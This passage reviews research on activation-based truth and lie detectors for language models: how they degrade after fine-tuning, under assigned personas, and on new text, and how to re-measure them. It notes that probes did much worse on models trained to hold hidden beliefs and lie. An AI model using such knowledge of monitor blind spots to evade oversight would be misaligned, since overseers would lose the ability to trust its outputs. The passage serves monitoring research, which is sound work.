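Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found the same problem in larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Duan trained probes on the original models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and signs that the model would refuse, then left the probes unchanged while updating the models. None of these probes targeted false claims, so the results are only indirect evidence about truth probes. The two main kinds of update were quantization, which stores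 a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, and fine-tuning, which trains the model further, here through small added adapters called LoRA. QLoRA combines the two by training the adapters on a quantized model.

| Update | Cases | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, adapters kept separate | 720 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA, adapters merged into the weights | 720 | 43% | 14% |
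| QLoRA | 240 | 54% | 14% |

The 2,520 cases are not independent experiments, because each is one combination of model, probe, layer, update and random training sample. Even so, the difference between quantization and fine-tuning is far too large to be explained by sampling error. It also makes sense, because quantization is meant to preserve the model's behaviour, whereas fine-tuning is meant to change it.

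A detector's AUC can fall slightly while its recall falls sharply at the low false-positive rates that matter when false claims are rare. For the high-stakes probes, the median AUC fell by only 0.014, but median recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 12 percentage points. The recall figures are rough because the test sets had at most about 150 negative examples, so a 1% false-positive rate meant one or two false alarms. Even so, an operator who checked only the AUC after an update could easily miss the loss of recall.

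Losses also varied with the type of content. Probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 in AUC in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for refusal probes. Duan suggests that fine-tuning displaces specific details more easily than broad themes. If that is right, probes that check names and dates in an explanation would need to be retested more often than probes that check its topic. But two of the seven fine-tuning conditions trained the models to handle personal information differently, which probably explains part of the gap.

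Duan also tried the label-free map on a smaller set of 216 cases, and it repaired all 111 that needed repair. A case counted as repaired if the map recovered half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC back above 0.70. That standard is lenient, but the typical result was much better than it required. Probes for personal information, for example, had a median AUC of 0.855 before the updates and 0.853 to 0.861 after the repair. Mismatched pairs of activations produced useless maps, so the repair depended on matching each text's old and new activations.

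This fix is easy for anyone who has kept the old model. It restores the ranking of claims, but you can't tell from an AUC whether the old threshold still gives the same false-positive rate.

### What the model is set to assert

Changing a model's instructions can change a truth probe's readings even if the model's weights stay the same. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models labelled as true 41 to 89% of the falsehoods believed in 1500, compared with 3 to 6% without the persona. The readings of linear truth probes also shifted towards "true" for these statements.

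This is preliminary evidence that a truth probe may track what a model is set to assert rather than what is true. Such a probe would tend to miss false claims that fit the persona. Alternatively, the model may represent the scholar's beliefs and the probe may detect them accurately, but a user still couldn't rely on the probe to check whether a claim is true.

Ghosh also removed the truth directions from the models' activations. This reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0 to 13%, so most of the false answers did not depend on those directions. The result comes from a forum post and covers only linear probes. Ghosh is fairly confident about the shift but less confident about its mechanism.

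Evaluators testing their own probes for this need to check whether the persona shifts the readings for every statement. *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) also applies truth probes to models playing historical figures. According to a forum post on the study, it compares false statements that the figure would accept with false statements on the same topics that the figure would reject. If a probe's readings shift only for the statements the figure would accept, the cause is the persona's beliefs and not role-play in general.

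*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that models encode traits such as assertiveness differently under different personas, and that probes for these traits vary in how well they work. A false-claim detector tested only on a model's default assistant persona may therefore perform differently when an operator gives the model another role.

Detecting deliberate lies is a related problem. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested four lie detectors, two of them activation probes. All four worked better on more capable models when a prompt led the model to lie, but both probes did much worse on 13 models that the researchers had trained to hold hidden beliefs. Lie detectors look for a mismatch between what a model says and what it believes, so these results don't directly test truth probes. They do show that a detector's success on prompted lies is weak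 evidence that it will work on lies that come from training.

### Transfers that have worked

Some probes carry over to new text. The linear probe that Obeso and colleagues built from answers to factual questions had an AUC of 0.87 on both those answers and long medical answers. In one of Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests, a DRIFT probe trained on HaluEval also transferred fairly well to HaluBench, reaching 0.725, compared with 0.804 for one trained on HaluBench itself.

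Most of their other transfers failed. Of the 30 combinations of different training and test collections, 26 had AUCs between 0.45 and 0.61. But these probes had little ability to transfer, because their AUCs averaged only 0.56 even on the collections they were trained on. The experiment is better evidence that these probes were poor than that probes in general can't transfer.

A probe's training method carries over to other models more reliably than a trained probe does. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained a new DRIFT probe for each of 12 models, with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. DRIFT's AUCs on HaluBench ranged from 0.77 to 0.92, and SAPLMA's ranged from 0.79 to 0.94. On TruthfulQA, DRIFT averaged only 0.67 and SAPLMA 0.71, so the choice of test collection mattered more than the choice of model. Li and colleagues report that how well their 16 detectors worked depended on both the task and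 the model.

Combined with Duan's results on quantization and the label-free maps, this makes a reasonable case for reusing probes across model versions, as long as someone refits or realigns them after fine-tuning. The evidence for using a truth probe on a new kind of text without testing it there is weaker.

### What to measure again

The base rate, the false-positive rate and the calibration can all change when the text or model changes, and labelling one random sample of the new claims provides some evidence about all three. Suppose an operator takes the detector from the ten-thousand-claim example, which had a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and uses it on a new subject. People label 1,000 random claims and find 10 false ones. The detector flags 9 of the false claims and 99 of the 990 true ones.

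The base rate is still about 1%, with an interval of 0.5 to 1.8%. The operator has to check this rate after a change of subject and also after a model update, because an updated model writes different claims.

The false-positive rate has doubled to 10%. With 990 true claims, the interval is 8 to 12%, so the increase is clearly real. The new text may contain more true claims that are hard to tell from false ones. Recall is much less certain, because the detector caught 9 of the 10 false claims, which is consistent with a recall anywhere from 60 to 98%. Planted false claims can help narrow that range.

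Calibration has changed too. On the old text, a flagged claim had a 15.4% chance of being false, but only 9 of the 108 flagged claims in the new sample (8.3%) are false. The interval around 8.3% runs from 4 to 15%, so it would be worth labelling more flagged claims before settling on a new figure. The base rate hasn't changed, so correcting for it wouldn't help. The operator has to refit the probabilities to labelled claims from the new text.
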